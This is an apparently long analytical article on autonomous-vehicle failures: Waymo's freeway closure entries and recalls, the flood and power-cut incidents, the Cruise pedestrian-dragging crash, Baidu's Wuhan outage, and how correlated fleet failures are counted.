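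A car may well have no record of the warning sign by the time it reaches the cones. On a US freeway, the first sign can stand about a mile before the closure, which is 55 seconds of driving at 65 mph. The networks in the scaling study by Baniodeh and colleagues received only five seconds of history, or about 145 metres at that speed. Advance notice from a road agency helps much more than the sign. If the agency's schedule raised the probability of a closure to 50% before the car saw the cones, the cones alone would then raise it to 95%.

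Cones also close a lane only by convention. US guidelines allow them to stand up to about 40 metres apart beside a closed lane on a 65 mph road, which leaves room for several cars to fit between them. Software can treat neighbouring cones as parts of an imaginary wall, but it should only join cones on the same side of a lane. Joining two cones on opposite sides would put a wall across the only open lane.

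Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes Hawkins's observation that the industry long expected freeways to be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers or left turns across oncoming traffic. Ordinary freeway driving is simple, but a car that responds in half a second and brakes hard needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with about 15 metres from 25 mph. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* points out that braking is often enough to get out of a confusing situation at city speeds. On a freeway, stopping in a live lane is dangerous, and the car will have gone a long way before a remote assistant can answer a question.

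### Phoenix, the Bay Area and the June recall

Waymo opened freeways to passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. It also described the construction zones as "pre-planned", so somebody had a record of the closures beforehand, and Waymo could in principle have marked those ramps as closed on its map for the night.

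Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place measures that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". The filing doesn't specify whether the restriction applied outside Phoenix or when it ended. On May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones separating an open freeway lane from closed lanes where crews were working, rather than entering by a closed ramp as had happened before.

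Waymo says that in the May cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It doesn't name those hazards, but they could include a slow vehicle ahead or a car merging from the side. The closed lane would then be the emptiest part of the road because the crew had cleared it of traffic, and a planner that gives most weight to avoiding other vehicles would tend to choose it.

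The account of Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, fits this explanation. He told reporters that his Waymo "started freaking out" near a point where all the lanes seemed to be merging, according to The Washington Times (2026). The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood, CBS News reported. What the software was responding to can't be determined from one passenger's impression, but at a merge, a car would have several vehicles to avoid and an empty lane beside it.

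The two causes are also hard to tell apart by watching the car. In a planner that multiplies weights by probabilities, like the one in the school-bus example, a closure that the software considers only 50% likely counts for half as much as a certain one. The car would drive the same way if the software were certain of the closure but gave it half the proper weight. Engineers can tell the difference from the logs, and they need to, because better training examples of cones would not correct a wrong weight.

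Waymo's safety board decided on June 8 to recall the 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. The interim remedy was to restrict freeway driving (NHTSA, 2026). From June 16, Waymo installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is a sensible addition because it doesn't depend on a definite detection. Waymo also made changes outside the driving software, such as identifying planned closures better and making remote assistants better able to help a car that has entered one.

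Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. Holt (2026) reported the return only on July 29, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Both dates could be right if Waymo drove without paying passengers for the first month, though Waymo's filing doesn't mention this.

### Eleven more entries

The June software did not stop Waymo's cars from entering closed freeway lanes. The company's second freeway filing, numbered 26E086 and dated November 19, lists eight cases between October 1 and November 6. According to the filing, as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo made a change on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

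Wilkins calls the November 6 change a software update, but Clubic describes it as an adjustment to where the cars could drive, which better fits the phrase "reduce exposure". The distinction matters for judging the result, because adjusting where the cars can drive does not change their ability to recognise a closure.

The restriction did not prevent the November 9 entries, but it may still have made entries less frequent. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If the restriction had halved that rate, the chance of at least one entry in any three-day period would still have been 28%. The three cars on November 9 may also have met the same closure, which would make their entries closer to one failure of the restriction than to three.

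The effect of the June software is also hard to judge. Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September, and the November recall covers cars with its sixth-generation system as well as the fifth, so its cars may have encountered more roadworks. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly, so the failure rate per closure is unknown.

### The traffic break

On November 6, the day of Waymo's restriction, one of its cars tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, as Hogan describes it, one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody behind can pass. This opens a gap ahead of them where others can remove debris or clear a crash. According to Rivers, the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police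 blocked its way.

In a traffic break, a patrol car closes the whole road without cones by swerving across the lanes with its lights on. The closure has no fixed position, so nobody could map it. Each lane becomes physically clear whenever the patrol car moves out of it, so software that looks for a clear path will keep finding one. Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because he thought an officer driving that way probably didn't want to be passed.

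The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". If that description is complete, the improvement would not have applied on a stretch of freeway without roadworks. The recall for police hand signals at junctions shows the same difficulty with fixing failures one situation at a time.

Hogan doubts the car would have hit anything, since Waymos are good at avoiding collisions. But he notes that workers or police beyond a traffic break believe the road is effectively closed. They may be standing in a lane, and they have less reason to watch for approaching cars.

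### California's order

On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It announced the order six days later, citing the traffic break and an incident in which three Waymos entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame.

The DMV's spokesperson dated the Route 101 entries to November 5, according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* in The Straits Times, but Waymo reported in its filing that three cars entered a closure on November 9. Either two groups of three cars did this within five days, or one of the dates is wrong. The DMV also said that the November incidents came "despite a prior restriction". If it meant the change Waymo made on November 6, that would fit the November 9 date, but it could have meant an earlier measure.

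To return, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, which goes beyond fixing the faults in the two incidents. Meanwhile, Waymo says it will keep testing on California freeways with specialists at the wheel, which should let it record closures while a person can intervene.

By November 17, Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the cars had been allowed on freeways in five of Waymo's 13 areas. The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. Waymo lists 11 cases and reports no collisions or injuries in them.

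Hawkins told KJZZ on November 23 that Waymo had already sent its fleet a software update for these problems. He was probably thinking of the hand-signal recall, which Waymo filed the same day and whose update was complete. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that the remedy for closed lanes was still in development, and Rivers wrote on November 30 that Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

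### How planners perform in simulated roadworks

Safety researcher Phil Koopman links the freeway failures to Waymo's move towards software that learns the whole driving task from examples. According to Clubic's summary of his interview with The Verge, he said that Waymo's cars have trouble with subtle details such as a gap between two cones, and that learned systems fail when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. This fits what is known about rare training data. But Koopman has no access to Waymo's software, and learning from examples would not by itself explain why the cars prioritised other hazards.

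A new benchmark allows a partial test of the idea. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary dashcam videos of US roadworks into simulated scenes. They matched each video against Google's street-level photographs to recover the camera's true position and the scale of the scene, then located the cones, barrels and other vehicles in three dimensions. To check the scenes, they replayed the human driver's path in the simulator and kept only those where it scored above 90 out of 100, which left 2,201 scenes from 17 cities.

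Ghosh and colleagues then had five publicly available planners drive through these scenes. Each planner received the exact position of every object, so it could not fail by overlooking a cone. All five had been trained on ordinary driving, without the roadworks scenes. In the main test, a lane counted as open only if the human driver had used it. In an easier version, every lane on the map counted as open.

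| Planner | Method | Score | Score with every mapped lane open | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 22.9 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 30.9 | 51.8% |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 43.0 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 53.0 | 57.4 | 2.2% |
| Pluto with a rule-based check | Both | 57.5 | 68.8 | 4.7% |

The planners that use written rules did much better than those that only learned from examples, which gives Koopman's view some support. The researchers think learned planners would improve with more training data from roadworks. Waymo has presumably trained on far more roadworks than these planners had, so the difference may not be the same size for its cars.

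The best planner scored only 57.5 even with perfect knowledge of where everything was, so better detection of cones would not be enough. It left the permitted lanes in 17.8% of scenes in the main test, but in only 1.2% when every mapped lane counted as open. Nearly all its departures in the main test were therefore into lanes that are on the map but that the human driver had avoided. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the planner relies on mapped centre lines, which help in normal driving but lead it the wrong way when roadworks require a lane change.

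The 17.8% probably includes some harmless choices, because a lane the human driver didn't use may also have been open. The reconstruction can also place a scene several metres (about a lane's width) from its true position on the map, although the replay test should remove the worst cases. These limits make the exact scores uncertain but are unlikely to explain the gap of more than 30 points between the best planner and the human driver.

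The collision figures are much less alarming than the scores. PDM-Closed hit something in only 2.2% of scenes but scored 53, partly because it drove very cautiously and partly because it strayed from the open lanes. A count of collisions would miss most of the problems, as with Waymo's 24 freeway entries.

### Detecting a flood and driving on

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected "potentially untraversable" water but continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed to recall 3,791 vehicles. SFist reported that the water swept the car into a creek.

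The sensors and perception software detected that the car might not be able to cross, but the car's response was wrong. Slowing down is right for shallow water, where the danger is skidding or throwing up spray. It helps very little in deep water, because about 30 centimetres of fast-flowing water can carry away a small car whatever its speed.

Slowing could still have been a good first step if the car had used the extra seconds to judge the depth and then stopped. Depth is hard to sense directly because cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface of muddy water. A stored map that includes the road's height could help. Still water is level, so its surface is as high as the road at the water's edge. If the mapped road dips 60 centimetres below that point, the water there is about 60 centimetres deep. This method would fail where the flood had washed the road away, and it would be less accurate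 in a strong current. Waymo has not said whether its cars do anything like this.

The defect affects only "higher speed roadways", which may be because stopping on a fast road can lead to a crash from behind. SFist guesses that slowing without stopping was probably an over-correction to earlier software that had made some cars stop in traffic for small puddles. The evidence for the puddle stops is a video on Reddit. The connection is plausible, because changing the software to make a car react less to puddles can easily make it react too little to floods.

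The earlier rule for braking at uncertain objects also applies to water. If driving into deep water is 50 times as harmful as stopping for nothing, the car should stop whenever deep water is more than about 2% likely. By that standard, "potentially untraversable" water was almost certainly a reason to stop. But a wet city has many puddles, and if one patch of water in 1,000 is too deep and the software wrongly flags 2% of the others, the fleet will make about 20 needless stops for every flood it avoids.

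On November 18, during San Francisco's heaviest rain for that date since 1918, at least five Waymos got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another Waymo that stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it.

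Those drivers were evidence that the water was passable, and a car could take that into account. It shouldn't rely completely on what other drivers do, since people also drive into floods that are too deep. Some of the stranded Waymos may have had good reason to stop, or may have stalled. But a car that stops in the middle of the water blocks the street and is still in danger if the water rises. Stopping before the water's edge and taking another street would avoid both problems.

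### Keeping the cars away

On the day of the flood, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy and required Waymo to amend its report to describe the final one. According to the filing, the interim remedy changed only where and when the cars could drive, though Engadget calls it a software update.

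Waymo could apply a restriction of this kind to the whole fleet within hours, whereas new driving software needs testing and may introduce new faults. The restriction also protects people while engineers look for the cause. But it only reduces how often a car meets the dangerous situation, and doesn't change what the car does there. Soon after the flood restriction took effect, a Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and in May the company suspended service there and in four Texas cities.

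Suppose a fleet meets 200 freeway closures a week and drives into one in 100 of them, or two a week. If it used published schedules to avoid 90% of the closures, it would meet 20 a week and, at the same rate, enter one every five weeks. But the remaining closures would be those missing from the schedules, such as emergency repairs and crashes, where crews may have had less time to set out signs and cones. If the cars entered one in 20 of those, they would still enter one a week, so avoiding 90% of the closures would only halve the failures.

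Restrictions are hard to get right when they depend on predicting where a crew will set out cones or which street will flood. A complete ban on freeways doesn't have this weakness, because freeways stay in the same place and the routing software can exclude them all. Stopping the whole service before a storm is similarly reliable. Timing also matters. Before the November 18 storm, Waymo watched the forecast and reduced its fleet, but it suspended service only after 11 a.m., and some cars were stuck by then.

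The following week Waymo acted sooner, stopping its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, before the next storms arrived. It gave no date for resuming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". That was a reasonable decision in a week when the mayor was asking everyone to avoid unnecessary travel. Running a taxi service this way would be harder in a city where difficult weather is common, such as Denver, where Waymo launched in September 2026 while still testing its cars in snow.

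## What the vehicle does when it is unsure, and why many fail at once

Keeping cars off the road only works when somebody foresees the problem. Otherwise, a car that cannot continue normally needs a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping, pulling over or asking a person for help. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymos sent so many requests for help at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Two years earlier, a Cruise robotaxi in the same city ran over a pedestrian and then pulled over without waiting for human help, dragging her along the road.

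### How a car estimates that it is unsure

A driving system can't observe its own mistakes directly, so engineers look for signs that tend to accompany them. The system may spread its scores for an object over several classes, or its forecast for a vehicle over several very different paths. A camera and a lidar may give conflicting readings. A car may have stood still for a minute with nothing visible in its way.

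Developers can also train several networks separately and compare their outputs. If five networks estimate the chance that a lane is open at between 93% and 96%, the car can probably continue. If their estimates range from 10% to 95%, the training data was not enough to determine the answer, and the car should slow down.

This method fails when all the networks have the same gap in their training. If each misread a certain scene 10% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be wrong together once in 100,000 such scenes. But if none of them has learned from anything like the scene, all five may confidently give the same wrong answer. The car then gets no warning that would trigger a fallback. Something similar may have happened with the towed pickup in Phoenix, where the software forecast the wrong path for a vehicle in plain view.

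### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

A car that is mildly unsure can slow down. If that doesn't resolve the problem, it can stop and send a question to remote assistance. If it can't continue the trip, it tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, so a car stopped in a traffic lane may qualify.

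According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote staff do not watch the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Waymo says these agents never drive, except for its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents and can move a stopped vehicle, as reported in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

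*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, examined remote assistance at seven US companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The report criticises slow connections, including Waymo's typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds to its overseas staff, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research concerns steering a moving car, which at 25 mph travels nearly six metres during a half-second round trip. A car that is waiting for advice doesn't move during the delay. The delay matters more at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, but Tesla gave Markey's office no figure for its own delay.

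For a stopped car, the wait for a free agent matters much more than the speed of the connection. The quality of the answer matters too, as the agent's mistake about the Austin school bus showed.

### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and knocked her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

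These details come from reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined them into one timeline. Smith (2024) cautions that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. That relationship is little reason to doubt the findings about the car, given how unflattering they are, though parts of Exponent's report are redacted.

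Exponent found that the car kept moving because of three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. It classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car stopped after 20 feet because its wheels were slipping against her body, and the software treated the slipping as a fault in the car's ability to move. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

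The software's predictions had also been overconfident before the crash. The software forecast that the woman would be out of its lane by the time the car arrived, so the car accelerated while she was still crossing in front of it. It then forecast paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the risk that they would collide. Exponent found that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

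Remote agents connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving by then. If it had stayed still for a few more seconds, someone might have kept it there. Koopman recommends such a wait after any collision. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

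Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because earlier robotaxis had been criticized for blocking traffic. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, was among the critics. It said in a filing with the state's utilities commission that driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times by August 2023.

Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an edge case, and the company kept its fleet running. The description may be accurate, but rare events are mainly when a car needs its fallback to work. California suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, and Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

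### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask remote assistance for confirmation and wait for an answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

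A car that detects no light from a traffic signal, and has no information about a power cut, has good reason to request help. Its cameras may have missed a working light, and entering a junction on red could be deadly. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dark and the cameras miss a working light one time in 500. When the car detects no light, the signal is then only about 33% likely to be dark. If the software has data showing that 90% of signals in the district have lost power, the same reading makes a dark signal more than 99.9% likely.

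Waymo (2026) gave the fullest figures in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help, an average of about two per car. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says in its summary of a city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this confuses stops with cars.

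Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. If every stop had been at a dark signal, the rate would have been up to one stop for every four or five signals crossed, so the true rate was lower. The count also doesn't measure how long each car blocked the road, and Waymo declined to disclose those times at the hearing.

### Why 70 people were not enough

One team can serve thousands of cars because the cars normally need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 30 agents are busy, and the number usually stays between about 19 and 41. A staff of 70 would almost always be enough.

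Now suppose a power cut affects 800 of the cars, and each needs an agent 10% of the time. Together with the rest of the fleet, they create work for 102 agents. If each request takes 30 seconds, the 70 agents can answer 140 a minute while about 204 arrive, so the queue grows by 64 a minute at first. Once 280 cars are waiting, the next one waits two minutes. The queue grows more slowly as waiting cars stop sending new requests, but those cars may be blocking junctions and causing trouble for others.

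Waymo says its cars had no notable problems in the first hours and that requests surged at about 5 p.m., around sunset, though it doesn't say whether darkness contributed. But Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told the hearing that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", as reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts could be true if a few streets were blocked early on, which mattered to the city but were too few to noticeably change Waymo's totals.

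Meanwhile, stopped cars were getting in the way of emergency services. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a Waymo was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later. SFCTA reports that a Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that Waymos blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

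Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for such emergencies, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). More staff would help, especially on the hotline, but agents hired for the worst hour of the year would be idle nearly all the time. It costs less to have the cars ask fewer questions. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often, and that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert.

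Whether the car asks for help should also depend on how long the answer will take. If proceeding without an answer has an expected harm of 1, and each second of waiting in a junction adds a harm of 0.02, the car should ask when the wait is ten seconds (a harm of 0.2) but cross cautiously by itself when the wait is ten minutes (a harm of 12). Waymo set its rule when its fleet was small and waits were presumably short, and says it is now adjusting the rule to its current scale.

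After a collision, the car has more reason to wait, because a person may be underneath it. If driving on carries an expected harm of 1,000, even a ten-minute wait is worthwhile. Cruise's car should have waited but moved, and many of Waymo's cars waited when they could probably have crossed. A single rule for every uncertain situation would fail in one of these cases.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

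On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Police began to receive reports at about 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). The outage affected at least 100 cars, and police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

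The cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars, so stopping in place wasn't safe there.

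凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy of stopping where they were. This explanation fits the pattern, but Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the commentary is right, the fallback made a communications fault much worse. A car should not need the cloud to detect nearby vehicles and find the edge of the road. Several US companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road, when they lose contact with remote staff. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the on-board system to handle that loss of contact safely by itself.

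Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) attributes the failures in Wuhan and San Francisco to centralised cloud systems, but the two seem to differ. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars kept working and mostly drove on once somebody answered them, so Waymo lacked people to respond, and faster servers would not have helped. In both cities, many cars depended on the same thing at the same time.

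Some cars can avoid a shared failure. Wuhan had more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so perhaps only a tenth stopped in traffic. The others may have been parked or connected differently. Baidu still suspended the service across the whole city and resumed it in three districts about four months later, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Baidu's failure also affected other companies, because China stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

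### One fault in every car

Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent. A driver who looks at a phone and misses a row of cones doesn't make the next driver miss it. Fog, ice or a badly marked junction can mislead many drivers in one place, but those drivers still differ in experience, attention and caution. Robotaxis with the same software differ mainly in what is around them.

Suppose people wrongly enter one lane closure in 100. If ten people pass a closure, the chance that seven or more of them enter it is about one in a trillion. Now suppose ten robotaxis pass each closure instead, and their software always misreads the layout of one closure in 100. All ten enter that closure, and none enters the other 99. Both groups average 0.1 entries per closure, but the robotaxis' failures all happen at the same one.

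Such clustering makes a failure rate much harder to estimate. If cars enter closed lanes seven times in one month and the seven mistakes are independent, the exact Poisson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 14.4 entries a month. If all seven happened at one closure for the same reason, they are closer to a single event. The interval for one event is 0.025 to 5.6 events a month, or 0.2 to 39 entries at seven entries per event. The best estimate is still seven entries a month, but the upper end of the interval is now about 220 times the lower end, instead of about five times.

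The clusters in real data have different sizes. A rough standard error for the total is

standard error ≈ √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is the number of failures in one cluster. Waymo's June 2026 freeway recall lists 13 entries on three days, with one, five and, in the Bay Area, seven cars. If each day's entries had a single cause, the standard error is √(1 + 25 + 49), or about 8.7. For 13 independent entries it would be √13, or 3.6. The 13 entries therefore tell us about as much about the rate as two or three independent ones would. Cars that entered on the same day may have been at different closures, in which case the truth lies somewhere in between.

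Clustering also makes a record without failures weaker evidence of safety. If cars pass closures 3,000 times without entering one, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 1,000, provided the passes are independent. But if those passes took place at only 30 closures and all the cars respond alike at each, there were effectively only 30 trials, and the software could still misread up to about one closure in ten.

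This problem affects Waymo's overall injury-crash rate less, because the crashes are spread over many places and other drivers cause a large share of them.

### One update for every car

Because the cars share software, a single correction can also reach the whole fleet. Waymo announced fleet-wide changes for dark signals within days of the power cut. About a month after the earlier collisions, every car had a replacement for the software that had misjudged the towed pickup. When a human driver learns from a bad experience at a dark junction, the lesson doesn't reach millions of others, and each year's new drivers start without it.

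When many cars fail at once, the fault can be easier to find. If seven cars enter the same closure, each records it from a different position, and engineers can replay the recordings through new software to check whether it would have responded correctly. After a human crash, investigators often have only a damaged car and the driver's recollection.

However, an update corrects only the faults that engineers have found. The changes Waymo described after the power cut dealt mainly with dark signals and emergency response. Over the July 4 holiday in 2026, Waymos stuck in San Francisco gridlock ran out of battery power and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Better handling of dark junctions does not stop cars in the same traffic jam from running down their batteries together.

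An update can also spread a new fault to every car, as Waymo's did in 2025 when its cars began to drive past stopped school buses. Developers reduce this risk by installing new software on a small part of the fleet first. If 1% of the cars receive it and the fault appears daily, engineers can stop the release before it reaches the other 99%. But this offers little protection against a fault that appears only in a large power cut, because all the cars will probably have the new software before the next such power cut.

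## How rare failures are counted and tested for

Installing new software on a few cars first helps only if somebody notices their mistakes. Waymo can search its own recordings for them, but everyone else depends on public records. Different agencies keep these records for different purposes, and most are created after a crash. The eleven entries into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 involved no collision, so none had to appear in the federal crash data.

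### What each public record catches

The robotaxi crash counts come from reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since the order was amended in June 2025, operators have had five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag went off, or a vehicle was towed away. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. The earlier version covered any amount of damage, so a drop in reports after June 2025 may reflect only the new threshold.

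In one report that Platform Aeronaut republished, a Waymo and a passenger car collided on a California freeway. Nobody was hurt and no airbag went off, so it is presumably a five-day report because the Waymo needed a tow. The form gives the weather, the type of road and the Waymo's movement, and records that the Waymo was within its operational design domain, but it has no field for whether the software made a mistake.

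The order covers even very small collisions. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The order also covers some crashes that a robotaxi may have helped cause without touching anything. But it doesn't require companies to report a car that drives at speed past a road crew and hits nobody.

Recall filings can cover failures without a crash. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety, even if it has already fixed the problem. The company therefore largely decides when to file and which cases to list. Waymo listed 13 freeway entries in its June 2026 recall and wrote that its safety committee had acted after "considering these and other events", but it did not describe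 the other events.

A driverless car can get a traffic citation only if someone witnesses the violation and state law lets police cite a car with no driver. In September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because state law allowed tickets only for a driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). Arizona and Texas let officers cite the vehicle's registered owner.

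California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, lets police report a robotaxi's "noncompliance" to the DMV. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a post on a little-known site, says DMV rules adopted on April 28 let police "cite the companies". These citations are probably the same as the noncompliance reports, since lawmakers had removed ordinary tickets from the bill. Either would help count failures if the DMV publishes the totals.

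Bystander videos have filled some of the gap. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report of a single incident. In November 2026, a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Freedom Bunker, while the California Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident. Bystanders tend to film odd behaviour in busy places, so they may miss a car that enters an empty closed lane at 3 a.m.

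California's disengagement reports count the times when a test car's software gave up control or its safety driver took over. Because they cover testing, they are of little use for judging robotaxis in service. They are also a poor way to rank companies, since a company that tests on difficult streets or tells its drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than a less careful one. In its 2025 draft rules, the DMV proposed reports on system failures, stalled vehicles and hard braking, which would suit driverless fleets better.

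NTSB investigations give by far the most detail about how a single failure happened. The NTSB reconstructed the queue of cars in Santa Monica from video, and in Austin it found the remote agent's mistake about the school bus, a mistake that no citation would have revealed. But the NTSB investigates too few crashes and violations to show how often such failures happen, and a full investigation commonly takes a year or more.

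### How many freeway entries were already public

After the November 2026 recall, press reports claimed that nine of the eleven closed-lane entries had been unknown before Waymo's filing. The correct number is probably seven or eight.

Two days before Waymo filed, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) had already reported the three cars near Burlingame and the one at the traffic break. The eleven appear to be individual cars, so these two incidents would account for four of them and leave seven.

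The conflicting dates for the Burlingame entries hardly affect the count. If the DMV's date of November 5 is right, they are among the eight incidents up to November 6 that Wilkins cites from the filing. If it is wrong, they are probably the three from November 9. Either way, three entries were public before the filing. The car at the traffic break would be a fourth if Waymo counted it, but a patrol car weaving across a freeway does not clearly amount to a "closed lane".

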